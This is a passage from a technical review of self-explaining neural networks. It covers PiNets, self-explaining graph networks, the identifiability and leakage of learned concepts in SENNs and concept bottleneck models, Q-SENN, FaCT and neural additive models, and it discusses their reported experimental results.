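Lobet and Chiaromonte also ran the most direct test of whether such weights are informative. They use the term pseudo-linear for models that multiply fixed features by weights from a neural network, and they built a version for images, the Pointwise-interpretable Network or PiNet. To avoid the second black box of learned concepts, a PiNet puts its weights on features that its designer chooses, in this case the pixels. An encoder condenses the image into internal features, and a decoder turns those into one weight per pixel. The model multiplies each weight by the value of its pixel, a step they call the second look, and adds up the products. In their main experiment, every weight πᵢ(x) lies between 0 and 1 and the score is

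a + b² · (π₁(x)x₁ + … + πₙ(x)xₙ),

where a and b are constants learned in training. Squaring b ensures that a higher weight always counts towards the same answer.

They propose four criteria for a faithful explanation, abbreviated MARS, and illustrate them with a photograph of a cat and a litter box. The explanation is *meaningful* if it marks the cat and not the box. It is *aligned* if it directly produces the prediction. It is *robust* if it does not depend on context such as the box, and *sufficient* if the model still predicts "cat" when given only the marked part of the photograph.

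PiNets are aligned by design if people can interpret the features, so the experiments cover the other three criteria. Robustness is a particular concern when weights depend on the input. A network could put all its weight on the cat because it detected the litter box. The explanation would then mark the cat's pixels correctly without showing that the network had relied on the box.

Measuring meaningfulness requires knowing the correct explanation, so Lobet and Chiaromonte generated ToyShapes, a set of grey images divided into quadrants. Each quadrant may contain a square, a circle or a triangle. The shapes vary in size and shade, and a quarter of them are only outlines. The model learns to tell whether an image contains at least one triangle, and the correct explanation is the pixels that make up the triangles.

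The detection score is the product of two rates, each averaged over the test images. The true detection rate is the average weight on triangle pixels, and the true abstraction rate is one minus the average weight on all other pixels. A map with weights of 0.9 on the triangles and 0.2 elsewhere scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and a perfect map scores 1. A map that gives every pixel the same weight c scores c(1 − c), which is at most 0.25, a useful reference point for chance.

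Lobet and Chiaromonte trained 30 networks of each variant, each time on 1,000 newly generated images, with 200 held back for validation. One variant had a deliberately naive decoder, a simple layer of units that did not encode which pixels are neighbours. They report that this variant classified the images accurately, but its weights looked random and its detection score was close to chance. Turning the weights into a black-and-white map did not help, whatever cut-off they used.

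This is the non-uniqueness problem in a trained network. The classification depends only on the sum of the weights for each image, and many different patterns of weights have the same sum. The encoder can detect whether there is a triangle, and the decoder then only has to spread weights over the pixels so that their sum is high or low accordingly. The explanation is aligned because every weight in it entered the sum, but it contains no information about where the triangle is.

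### Better weights, and the comparison with Grad-CAM

Lobet and Chiaromonte's most important repair was a better decoder, which replaced the simple layer with transposed convolutions. These enlarge a coarse map step by step and keep each part of it matched to the corresponding part of the image. With this decoder the weights formed coherent shapes over the triangles, although training still used only the yes-or-no labels. They also tried adding up the weights without multiplying them by pixel values. The detection scores varied more between the 30 runs but remained far above those of the naive variant. So most of the improvement came from how the decoder arranges its output in space, and comparatively little came from multiplying weights by features.

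Three further techniques helped:

- **Recursive stabilisation.** Multiply the image by its weights, feed the result back into the model, and penalise any change in the weights. This is meant to make explanations robust and sufficient. It reduced the accuracy that the models lost when they received only the filtered image, although several still lost a noticeable amount.
- **Ensembling.** Average ten PiNets. An average of weighted sums over the same pixels is again a weighted sum, so the combined model still has one readable weight per pixel. An average of ten decision trees has no such convenient form.
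- **Supervision.** Show the model the correct pixels for some training images. Only 25 such maps, about 3 percent of the training examples, brought the weights close to perfect after thresholding. Lobet and Chiaromonte caution that biased or incomplete annotations would produce equally flawed explanations.

Lobet and Chiaromonte compared the PiNets with Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that builds a heat map from the gradients of an ordinary image network, in this case one with the same architecture as the PiNets' encoder. With the unaltered maps, every PiNet except the naive one tended to mark the triangles better than Grad-CAM. When they converted the maps to black and white at the best possible cut-off, the default PiNet fell slightly behind Grad-CAM. Recursive stabilisation or ensembling brought it level, and only supervision put it clearly ahead. The supervised PiNets had the advantage of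 training on correct maps, which the network behind Grad-CAM never received.

Using the best cut-off was a generous assumption, because they chose it with the correct answers for the test images, which are rarely available in practice. They therefore also measured how wide a range of cut-offs would reach a given detection score. For a score of at least 0.5 or 0.75, Grad-CAM had a wide range and the default PiNet did slightly worse. For 0.9, Grad-CAM's range was much narrower than those of the PiNets that reached this level. PiNets also lost less accuracy than the ordinary network when given only the filtered image. They took roughly twice as long to train but produced their explanations almost instantly.

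The case for PiNets over Grad-CAM therefore depends more on alignment, which Grad-CAM lacks by definition, than on finding the triangles. The value of alignment depends on robustness, because weights computed from the wrong part of an image are also aligned. Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that they did not test robustness thoroughly. The loss of accuracy on filtered images measures it only indirectly, and ToyShapes has no equivalent of the litter box.

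They also suspected that a yes-or-no label constrains the weights too little, so they trained a PiNet on satellite images with only three numbers as the label for each image: the counts of pixels that showed water, showed no water, or were unusable. They compared it with a standard segmentation model trained on hand-marked maps, scoring each model by the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the total area the two cover. For water, the PiNet scored 0.256 and the standard model 0.332. For dry land, the scores were 0.819 and 0.814. That is a good result for a model trained without maps, but the task suits the design unusually well because a flooded area, unlike the presence of a triangle, is a sum over pixels. Both models also used the same encoder, which other researchers had already trained on satellite data.

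### Self-explaining graph networks

The same difficulty arises with graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Self-explaining graph networks predict a label for a graph and present part of it, a subgraph, as the explanation. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested several of these networks on two sets of chemical compounds and two sets of artificial graphs.

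Two of their measures, sufficiency and necessity, are easy to interpret. The network should give the same answer when it receives only a sufficient explanation, and a different answer when a necessary explanation is removed from the input. Christiansen and colleagues repeated both tests with random subgraphs of the same size, because a figure such as 0.5 is hard to interpret without a comparison. The table gives some of the results, with those for random subgraphs in brackets. GISST learns an importance score for every edge, and both versions of PIGNN compare parts of the graph with learned typical examples.

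| Network and data | Accuracy | Answers that changed with only the explanation (lower is better) | Answers that changed without the explanation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN+P, compounds that may enter the brain | 0.86 | 0.07 (0.20) | 0.33 (0.22) |
| GISST, compounds that may enter the brain | 0.87 | 0.29 (0.21) | 0.16 (0.20) |
| PIGNN+T, artificial graphs | 0.98 | 0.21 (0.57) | 0.58 (0.56) |
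| PIGNN+P, artificial graphs | 1.00 | 0.59 (0.50) | 0.01 (0.50) |

The last row is the graph counterpart of the naive PiNet. In these artificial graphs, the label depends only on whether a small house-shaped subgraph or a five-node ring is attached to a random graph. PIGNN+P classified every test graph correctly, but it changed 59 percent of its answers when given only its explanation, and 1 percent when the explanation was removed. A random piece of the graph affected the prediction far more than the explanation did. On the chemical data in the first row, the same design gave explanations clearly better than random ones, so neither result is much evidence of how it would perform on new data.

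These are averages over five runs, some of which differed widely, and Christiansen and colleagues call the work preliminary. To explain the PIGNN results, they suggest that the network's reasoning does follow its learned examples, but that translating those examples back into nodes and edges is inexact.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) analyzes networks, including GISST, in which one part selects a subgraph and another predicts the label from it, while training rewards small selections. It proves that, if the network is perfectly accurate and each edge is either fully selected or left out, training reaches its optimum exactly when every explanation is a smallest subgraph that still gets the same label. The paper calls these trivial explanations.

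They then proved that a trivial explanation can have a faithfulness of zero. Their faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of a sufficiency score and a necessity score, so it is zero if either of them is. Their proof uses a classifier that outputs yes if a graph contains at least one edge. For a graph with several edges, any single edge is a trivial explanation. Deleting that edge never changes the output, because the other edges remain, so the explanation's necessity is zero and its faithfulness is too.

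A fair objection is that a single edge is a good reason for saying that a graph has an edge. Under this definition, only an explanation that lists every edge would have a faithfulness above zero, and such a list would be useless for a large graph. The theorem is therefore as much a criticism of the measure as of the networks. It does show that training for the smallest explanation conflicts with scoring for necessity.

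Another theorem by Azzolin and colleagues is harder to dismiss. A classifier that outputs yes only if every node has an edge follows a different rule from the classifier above. Yet whenever both output yes, any single edge is a trivial explanation for both, and whenever both output no, any single node is. No collection of trivial explanations, however large, is therefore enough to distinguish the two classifiers. Trivial explanations can also mislead. In a graph of three nodes with one edge between two of them, the stricter classifier outputs no because the third node is isolated, but a trivial explanation may consist of either of the connected nodes.

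The problem does not arise when a graph gets its label because it contains a certain pattern, such as a ring of atoms. For these tasks, Azzolin and colleagues prove that a smallest explanation is also sufficient in a stronger sense, meaning that putting back any of the omitted nodes and edges cannot change the answer. For other tasks, they add a second, readable model that handles properties such as simple counts, while the graph network handles the patterns. On three artificial and five real datasets, the combination performed at least as well as the usual self-explaining networks.

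## What the learned concepts stand for

A SENN can use the raw features as its concepts, in which case their meanings are already known. If the network learns its own concepts instead, someone has to work out what each one measures, and a statement such as "concept 3 added 2.1 points to the score" is only as informative as that interpretation. The training objective does less to determine what the concepts mean than one might expect.

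### What the loss leaves open

Take a trained SENN with concepts h(x) and weights θ(x), and pick any invertible matrix A, a table of numbers that mixes the concepts in a way that another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Now replace h by Ah and θ by A⁻ᵀθ, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse with its rows and columns swapped. Every score stays the same:

(A⁻ᵀθ)ᵀ(Ah) = θᵀA⁻¹Ah = θᵀh.

The stability penalty, which compares ∇ₓf with θᵀJₕ, also stays the same when an invertible matrix A mixes the concepts. The mixing turns Jₕ into AJₕ and θᵀ into θᵀA⁻¹, so their product is still θᵀJₕ. The decoder can apply A⁻¹ first and rebuild the image as well as before.

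Suppose one concept measures loops and the other measures strokes, and a digit has the values (2, 1) and the weights (3, −1). The loop contributes 6 and the stroke −1, for a score of 5. Another network might learn the sum and the difference of these two quantities. Its concept values would then be 3 and 1. With weights of 1 and 2, they would contribute 3 and 2, which also add up to 5. The stroke counts against the predicted class in the first explanation, while both concepts count in favour of it in the second. The prototypes would differ too, since the images with the most loop and stroke combined need not be those with the most loop.

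With fixed features, at most one set of weights can make the stability penalty zero. With learned concepts, the penalty no longer determines a single explanation, because it is the same for all the mixtures. Only the sparsity term can differ between them. If it sums the absolute values of the concepts, it is 3 for the first network and 4 for the second, so training would favor the first. But this term was very weak in the original experiments, and a network can also lower it by shrinking all its concepts and enlarging the weights to match, without making anything sparser.

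In the extreme case, a SENN is just an ordinary classifier. A standard digit network computes ten class scores and chooses the largest. If those scores are treated as the concepts, and each has a fixed weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, the stability penalty is zero because the weights never change. The prototypes would look convincing, since the images with the highest "seven" score would all be clear 7s. But the explanation would amount to saying that the image is a 7 because it looks like a 7. The reconstruction term discourages this, because ten class scores contain little information about a digit's slant or thickness. How strongly it does so depends on ξ, the strength the designer chooses for that term.

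### Two black boxes

This freedom supports Lobet and Chiaromonte's objection that a SENN with learned concepts joins two black boxes, the encoder and the parametrizer. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that in other models that predict through concepts, the network that extracts the concepts is still uninterpretable.

The best reply is that people can use an instrument without understanding how it works. A doctor can rely on a blood test without knowing its chemistry, provided someone has checked the results against patients whose condition was known. People could likewise rely on a SENN's concepts without being able to read the encoder, as long as each concept reliably tracks something they can name. Such checks are easier on a SENN than on an ordinary network, because a SENN has a short list of quantities to test one at a time.

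But this reply only works if the checks succeed. It also applies better to the encoder than to the parametrizer, because a relevance weight can't be checked against anything in the image. Two research groups have run such checks on handwritten digits.

### A 9 with the concepts of a 2

Zheng and colleagues tested whether small changes to an image can alter its concepts without altering its label. They used the SENN designers' own code to train a network with twelve concepts. For an image x with label y, and a target image xₜ of a different digit, they searched for an altered image x* that minimises

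‖h(x*) − h(xₜ)‖ + λL_y(f(x*), y).

The first term pulls the concept values towards those of the target, the second penalises a wrong label, and λ here sets the balance between them. No pixel could change by more than 0.3. On the usual scale, where black is 0 and white is 1, a change of that size is noticeable, though the paper describes the original and altered images as visually close.

In their main example, the altered image still looked like a 9 and the network still classified it as a 9, but its concept values had moved close to those of a 2. The weights were "generally unaffected". Zheng and colleagues had expected the weights to respond as if the input were a 2, and they leave open why this did not happen. Multiplying nearly the same weights by the concept values of a 9 or by values close to those of a 2 gave the answer 9, so the weights must have mostly determined the class in this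 example.

They repeated the attack on every test image. For each image, they tried 100 random targets and recorded how close an altered version could get to the concepts of a different digit. These distances were generally smaller than the distance from an unaltered image to its nearest neighbour of the *same* digit, even though that neighbour was chosen from the whole test set.

SENN's stability ratio cannot detect this failure. An attack that greatly changes the concepts but not the weights increases only the denominator, so the ratio is near zero, the best possible value.

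PrototypeDL, a network by Li and colleagues (2018), shows the same gap more starkly. It learns typical examples of each digit, called prototypes, and uses an image's distances to them as its concepts. Because it combines these distances with constant weights, its stability ratio is exactly zero for every image. Zheng and colleagues trained one with fifteen prototypes and attacked it under the same limit on pixel changes. For one image of a 2, the distance to the nearest prototype of a 2 rose from 0.23 to 1.12, which left a prototype of a 0 as the closest, at 0.94, yet the network still classified the image as a 2. Across the test set, the altered images were about as far from the prototypes of their own digit as from those of the nearest wrong digit.

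Attacks of this kind also fool ordinary networks, and they require a deliberate search, so they are weak evidence of how often concepts go wrong on unaltered images. They still matter because stability was one of the main reasons to prefer SENNs to LIME and SHAP. Zheng and colleagues propose training the encoder on altered images or limiting how fast h changes with x.

### Comparing learned concepts with named ones

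Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, took a more direct approach and compared learned concepts with ones that people had named. In their method, a user defines a concept by supplying images that have it and images that lack it. A new image gets a high score if its internal representation in the network lies closer to the first group than to the second. They trained a SENN with five concepts on MNIST and correlated the relevance weight of each with the scores for four named concepts:

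| SENN concept | Loop | Vertical line | Horizontal line | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.28 | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| 3 | −0.47 | 0.10 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.00 | −0.63 | 0.07 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar match concept 2 with vertical lines, concept 3 with horizontal lines and concept 5 with loops, and describe concepts 1 and 4 as "not well covered". This is a better result than informal attempts to read SENN's prototypes would suggest. Still, a correlation of 0.71 accounts for only about half of the variation in a weight, and concept 5 is more strongly linked to the absence of horizontal lines than to the presence of loops.

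The named concepts are also cruder than they sound, because they are assigned by digit rather than by image. Every 2 counts as having a loop, however the writer drew it. The digits 1, 4 and 7 are labelled as having a vertical line and no curvature, and the other seven as having curvature and no vertical line, so those two columns of the table are nearly the same test with the sign reversed. A learned concept whose weight rose for 1s, 4s and 7s would correlate with "vertical line" even if it had nothing to do with lines.

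Another problem is that a weight shows how much a concept counts for a given image, not what the concept value measures. If a SENN had constant weights, this test would find no correlation even if one of its concepts detected loops perfectly. Both the poor matches for concepts 1 and 4 and the good matches for the other three are therefore weaker evidence about the encoder than they appear.

### Leakage

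Even a concept with a correct name can carry information that the name does not cover. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. These models learn from data in which people have marked the concepts. They first predict the concepts, then predict the label from those predictions alone.

Suppose such a model has to tell 8s from 9s and has only one concept, "contains a loop". Both digits contain a loop, so a yes-or-no answer couldn't distinguish them. But the concept value is usually a graded number. If training pushes it to 0.8 for 8s and 0.9 for 9s, the last layer can separate the digits by checking whether the value exceeds 0.85. A user would correctly read that both images contain a loop, but would learn nothing about why the model labeled them differently. Rounding the value to 0 or 1 would remove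 the extra information in this example. Rounding is less of a safeguard with more concepts, since five yes-or-no values have 32 combinations, more than enough to encode ten digits.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) credits Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) with identifying the problem. According to the survey, they found significant leakage when a model learned its concepts and its task together, even if training explicitly removed correlations between the concepts.

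*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes leakage as a problem for all concept bottleneck models. It cites Yan and colleagues (2023), who replaced the concepts with random words and got similar accuracy. Many recent models compute a concept's value as the similarity between an image and a phrase. With enough phrases, even meaningless ones, the similarities together describe the image well enough for the last layer to classify it. De Santis and colleagues add that leakage makes explanations unsatisfying to users, who can see that the few most important concepts contribute much less than all the others combined. Their remedy is to limit how many concepts may contribute to a decision.

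SENNs learn their concepts and their task together, so they have the same weakness, and two parts of their design make it worse. The reconstruction term rewards the encoder for storing a digit's slant, thickness and size in the same few numbers, which favors mixing several properties in each number. And because the parametrizer takes the whole image as input, information about the label can reach the score without passing through the concepts, as apparently happened with the altered 9.

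### Concepts for road scenes

The original SENN was also too computationally demanding for large images, because it needs a decoder that reconstructs the whole image and a Jacobian with an entry for every pair of concept and pixel. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *C-SENN*, tried to adapt the design to photographs taken from a car's dashboard, and they report that the original SENN could not run on these images. The task was to predict which of four actions were possible: driving forward, stopping, turning right or turning left.

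Their starting point was their own earlier modification of SENN. It replaces the decoder with a much smaller network that judges whether a set of concepts belongs to a given image, and it computes the stability penalty from the features of an object detector instead of the pixels. That made training possible, but the concepts were hard to interpret. C-SENN drops the small judging network and adds two training terms:

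- The first term pulls together the concept values of images that have the same correct action, and pushes apart those of images that do not.
- The second term uses a copy of each image in which white noise replaces everything except the detected objects. Each concept should vary in the same way across the originals and the copies, and different concepts should not be correlated with each other.

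Sawada and Nakamura measured accuracy with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model. Averaged over the four actions, C-SENN scored 0.618 and the earlier modification 0.539. A concept bottleneck model trained on 21 human-labelled concepts, such as "green light", scored 0.610. C-SENN beat it at stopping and turning right but not at the other two actions. An ordinary network scored only 0.367, which is so low that it probably reflects that particular network more than the value of concepts.

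C-SENN also had 21 concepts, but they correlated little with the 21 that people had labelled. Some responded to the right-hand side of objects and others to the foot. Sawada and Nakamura think such concepts could reveal something new. They may be right, as the right-hand side of an object could well matter for turning right. But the correlation would also be low if the concepts had no simple meaning, and Sawada and Nakamura judged them mainly by looking at heat maps. They also note that single concepts covered several objects, which they would like to avoid.

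The first of the two new terms encourages similar concept values for all images with the same correct action. The easiest way to satisfy it is with concepts that encode the action, which makes the model in effect an ordinary classifier. The second term works against this by requiring the 21 concepts to be uncorrelated.

### Fixed weights and shared features

Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, removed one of the two black boxes. Their model has no parametrizer, and its weights are the same for every image. The class scores are

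y = αWf + b,

where f holds 50 learned features, b holds one constant per class, α is a single positive number, and every entry of the matrix W is −1, 0 or 1. A feature therefore counts for a class, counts against it or plays no part, and each class uses only five features on average.

To build the model, Norrenbrock and colleagues train an ordinary network with an extra term that encourages its features to respond to different parts of the image. They select 50 features, fit a last layer with few large weights, set the small weights to zero and round the rest to α or −α. Then they keep the last layer fixed while the rest of the network adapts to it. They run this cycle of fitting, rounding and adapting four times.

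These restrictions remove much of the freedom that the original loss leaves. The features can still be reordered, but most other ways of mixing them would produce weights other than −α, 0 or α, or would involve too many features per class. The restrictions also discourage the extreme case in which concepts are class scores. On datasets with more than 50 classes, classes have to share features, and a feature with the same weight for two classes changes both scores equally, so it cannot help to separate them.

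The table gives the accuracy of each method with ResNet-50, a standard image network, in percent. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. In TravelingBirds, each species appears against its own type of background during training but not during testing, so a model that relies on the background fails.

| Model | CUB | ImageNet | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
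| Ordinary network | 86.7 | 76.1 | 39.4 |
| Ordinary network with a sparse last layer added afterwards | 77.7 | 58.0 | 36.0 |
| Concept bottleneck model with labelled concepts | 82.2 | – | 36.9 |
| Earlier version of Q-SENN with graded weights | 85.7 | 72.7 | 64.1 |
| Q-SENN | 85.9 | 74.3 | 67.3 |

On ordinary data, Q-SENN lost 0.8 points on birds and 1.8 on ImageNet. On TravelingBirds it gained almost 28 points, and the version with graded weights already achieved most of that gain. The concept bottleneck model did worse than the ordinary network on TravelingBirds, so learning from named concepts did not stop it from using the background. The comparison does not include the original SENN, which could hardly have been run on images of this size.

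It is less clear whether the features mean something to people. CUB lists attributes for each bird, such as the colour of its wings, and Norrenbrock and colleagues measured how much a feature's average value differs between birds with and without the attribute that fits it best. The ordinary network scored 1.0, Q-SENN 2.2 and the concept bottleneck model, which had trained on some of these attributes, 3.0. Q-SENN would have scored 3.1 without rounding its weights, so the step that makes the last layer easiest to read also made the features match the listed attributes less closely. However, rounding made the predictions less dependent on a single feature. The most important one accounted for 30 percent of the total effect with rounding and 47 percent without it.

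Norrenbrock and colleagues also tried to name the features automatically with CLIP, a pretrained model that measures how well a caption fits an image. For each feature, they ranked all the listed attributes by how well they matched it according to the human labels, then checked where CLIP's choice fell in that ranking. On average it ranked 43rd, while a random choice would have ranked around 157th. CLIP's choices were therefore much better than chance, but far from reliable as names. They acknowledge that measuring interpretability requires experiments with people.

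### Tracing concepts back to pixels

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues address the other black box, the encoder. They build FaCT from B-cos layers, which have no biases and respond more strongly the better their weights align with the input. Any stack of these layers acts on an image as a single matrix, which differs from image to image. They insert a sparse autoencoder at a chosen depth. This small network rewrites the features at each position in the image as a combination of at most 8, 16 or 32 concepts out of 8,192 or 16,384, and the remaining layers receive only that combination.

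The score for each class is the exact sum of the concepts' contributions. The value of each concept is also an exact sum of contributions from the pixels, so a user can see which part of the image activated it. In one example, the network mistook a basketball game for volleyball. Concepts that appeared to represent balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to the scores for both sports, which makes the mistake easy to understand.

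An exact sum can still be uninformative, as the PiNet with the naive decoder showed. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore deleted concepts in order of their reported contributions. The score fell faster than when they used the rankings from the post-hoc methods they compared, which suggests that the contributions identify the concepts that matter. Part of the steep drop in the early layers came from a handful of concepts that were active in every image, but the score still fell faster than with the other rankings when they exempted these concepts from deletion.

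On ImageNet, FaCT lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy compared with the same B-cos network without concepts. In a study, 38 volunteers each looked at the ten images that most activated a concept and rated how interpretable it was on a five-point scale. FaCT's concepts scored clearly higher than individual channels of the original network. Highlighting the pixels responsible for the activation raised the ratings further, by about half a point for concepts from early layers. These ratings measure whether people felt they could see a meaning. The volunteers did not have to predict which new images would activate a concept, which would have been a stricter test.

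Some concepts still got low ratings, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues write that a faithful explanation of this kind does not guarantee interpretable concepts. Automatic naming gave mixed results here too. It labelled the concept for balls "balls", but the one for limbs "flexible". The concepts also varied somewhat with the autoencoder's sparsity setting. Sets learned with different settings had a similarity of 0.76 in an early layer and 0.70 in a late one, on a scale where identical sets score 1.

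FaCT does not include a comparison with SENN. It would be the better choice for someone who wants to know where in an image a concept comes from, because users have to guess this from SENN's prototypes. But a SENN with five concepts gives a much shorter explanation than a model with thousands, even if only some of those thousands are active in a given image.

### Do concepts need labels?

Sinha and Zhang's survey calls concepts that a network learns without labels "low-trust and less reliable overall". It lists four problems: the concepts pick up accidental correlations, have ambiguous meanings, are inconsistent, and reduce accuracy. The results of Q-SENN and FaCT suggest that the loss of accuracy can be small. The charge of inconsistency assumes that images of the same class should share most of their concepts. That standard is debatable, because a concept that was really just a class score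 would meet it perfectly.

The ambiguity is harder to dismiss, and two papers from 2026 respond to it by reintroducing labels. De Santis and colleagues, like FaCT, use a sparse autoencoder, but they use it to extract concepts from an ordinary trained network. They then give a language model, GPT-4.1, ten images that strongly activate a concept and ten that do not, and it proposes a name. They treat this name only as a hypothesis about what the concept measures. The language model therefore labels up to about 1,000 images for whether the named concept is present, and they train a new concept layer on those labels rather than attaching the name to the autoencoder's output. With the same number of contributing concepts, the resulting models were more accurate than earlier concept bottleneck models.

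De Santis and colleagues choose a name first and then train a concept to fit it, which reverses the 2018 procedure. Labels also keep the model from mixing concepts, because a blend of "loop" and "stroke" would no longer match the labels for either.

But the labels have to be right. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained without concept labels can learn completely misaligned concepts, and that labels from vision-language models, which process both images and text, are not entirely reliable either. They have experts label a small part of the data, then spread those labels to other images that a vision-language model represents similarly. With expert labels for as little as 1 percent of the data, their method predicted concepts more accurately than models that relied on a vision-language model alone.

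Accurate concepts can still carry unwanted information about one another. Debole and colleagues measure this separately, because higher accuracy does not always reduce it.

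## The neural additive model: one small network per feature

A NAM does not have the problem of naming learned concepts, because each of its terms depends on a single feature that already has a name. If the data have n features, the model has n separate networks, each of which takes in one number and returns one number. The score is the sum of their outputs plus a constant:

η = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

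This is Hastie and Tibshirani's GAM formula with a neural network in place of each smoother, and a link function still connects the score to the prediction. In the standard version, each network has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, so each curve has 6,401 adjustable parameters.

The idea is older than deep learning. Generalized additive neural networks date from 1994, and in 1999 William Potts published a procedure for building them. It started with one hidden unit and a direct linear connection for each feature. An analyst then inspected each feature's plot, added units where the curve seemed too simple, removed them where it seemed straight, and retrained the model. According to Agarwal and colleagues, this was so laborious that the networks stayed very small, typically with one hidden unit per feature. A NAM instead gives every feature far more capacity than it is likely to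 need and relies on penalties to limit overfitting.

### Training all the curves together

Hastie and Tibshirani's procedure re-estimates one curve at a time. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) explains that boosted trees gradually extend the existing curves instead of learning new ones in every round. A NAM adjusts all its networks at the same time by backpropagation, the usual way to train a neural network. Since the score is a sum, every network receives the same error signal for a given example and adjusts its weights using only that signal and its own feature.

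The training loss adds two penalties to the prediction error. One is the average squared output of the feature networks, which pulls each curve towards zero unless the data support a contribution. The other is the squared size of the weights. Agarwal and colleagues also use dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, and feature dropout, which switches off whole feature networks. They intended feature dropout to make the model spread a contribution across correlated features, but after tuning they set its rate to zero on four of five datasets.

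### Why ordinary networks smoothed over jumps

Earlier GAMs built from trees had found sharp jumps in medical data that smooth curves missed. To test whether neural networks could learn such jumps, Agarwal and colleagues made a toy dataset with one feature. They took 100 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, gave each a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and used that probability to generate 100 yes-or-no labels for each value. Because the probabilities are random, a network can fit the data only by memorising them.

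A network with 1,024 ReLU units learned a fairly smooth curve even after 10,000 passes through the data, and so did one with three hidden layers, although both were large enough to fit every jump. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the cause is a known tendency of ReLU networks to learn smooth functions.

The task is hard because the curve has to be so steep. Going from a probability of 0.1 to 0.9 raises the log-odds by 4.4, and neighbouring points are only about 0.02 apart, so the curve needs a slope of about 220. The output of a ReLU unit is flat up to some point and then rises at a constant slope. A unit steep enough to make the jump therefore also changes the curve everywhere beyond it, and other units have to cancel that effect almost exactly. The difficulty lies in the training, since the network can represent such a curve. In a footnote, Agarwal and colleagues report that the problem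 does not occur when every training step uses the whole dataset instead of a small random batch.

Their solution was the exp-centred unit, or ExU:

h(x) = f(eʷ(x − b)).

Here, b sets where the unit starts to respond and eʷ sets how steeply. With w = 4 the slope is about 55, and with w = 5.4 it is about 220. Adding 1 to w multiplies the slope by about 2.7, so training can produce a very steep unit without a very large weight.

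The function f is a ReLU with a cap, which is 1 in the version Agarwal and colleagues used for real data. With that cap, the output of a unit with w = 4 rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of about 0.018 and stays flat afterwards. The unit is in effect a step, which the output layer can flip and scale as needed. ExUs failed on the toy data when w had the usual starting values, so they start w at around 3 to 4, which makes the curve random and jagged before training begins. With these settings, the network fitted the toy data much better than the ReLU networks had.

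*Higher-order Neural Additive Models* (2022) points out that eʷ is always positive, so an ExU with a ReLU outputs zero for every input on one side and learns nothing from those inputs. The proof leaves out b, so it overstates the problem. Units with different values of b cover different parts of the range, though a unit whose b lies above all the data would never learn. The cap makes this worse because w and b are then updated only by the few examples on the short ramp.

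ExUs let a network memorise random jumps, but also noise, so they need strong regularisation. On the card-fraud data, the best setting switched off 80 percent of the hidden units at each training step. On a hospital dataset, where the rate was 20 percent, the thinned-out networks gave jagged curves for age, but the full network, which in effect averages them, gave a much smoother one.

Most users may not need ExUs. Agarwal and colleagues chose between ExUs and ordinary ReLU networks through tuning, and ended up with ReLU networks on three of five datasets. On one of these, California house prices, the ReLU networks still learned sharp jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles. The two designs were about equally accurate on the hospital data. They report a clear gain from ExUs only for card fraud, from about 0.974 to 0.980.

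Trees may still have an advantage where jumps are common. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) attributes the strength of an additive model made of stumps (trees with a single split) partly to the thresholds and plateaus in tabular data, which a stump reproduces exactly and a smooth network has to approximate. On an abalone dataset, where the true curves seem smooth, the stumps produced unnecessary steps and a smooth model did better.

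### From curves to a list of contributions

The height of each curve is initially arbitrary, because adding 1 to every value of one curve and subtracting 1 from every value of another leaves all the scores the same. After training, Agarwal and colleagues therefore subtract each curve's average over the training data from that curve and add it to the constant β. A positive value then raises the score relative to its average, and a negative value lowers it.

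To explain one prediction, a user looks up the case's value on each curve and lists the results. Suppose a lender has trained a NAM on three features, and β is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 percent risk of default. One borrower's prediction might look like this:

| Term | Contribution to the log-odds | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.2 | starts at 0.11 |
| Two missed payments | +1.1 | × 3.0 |
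| Debt of $30,000 | +0.4 | × 1.5 |
| Twelve years of credit history | −0.6 | × 0.55 |
| Total | −1.3 | 0.27 |

Odds of 0.27 are a probability of about 21 percent. The last column is often the easiest to explain, because two missed payments triple the odds whatever the borrower's other features are.

Agarwal and colleagues did the same for two real applicants in a dataset of credit scores. For the applicant with the high score, the largest contributions came from an average account age of 235 months and from using none of the available revolving credit. For the other applicant, they came from having 57 credit agreements in total and from still owing 68 percent of the original amount on instalment loans.

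Centring also lets a user delete a feature's curve from a trained model without changing the average score. The average predicted probability can still change, so Agarwal and colleagues' statement that deletion introduces no bias into the predictions is exactly true only of the score. Suppose the other terms always add up to −2, and the curve adds 2 for half the people and subtracts 2 for the rest. The two groups' probabilities are 50 percent and 1.8 percent, which average 26 percent. Without the curve, everyone has a score of −2 and a probability of 12 percent. The average predicted risk has fallen by more than half, so the constant would need to be adjusted again.

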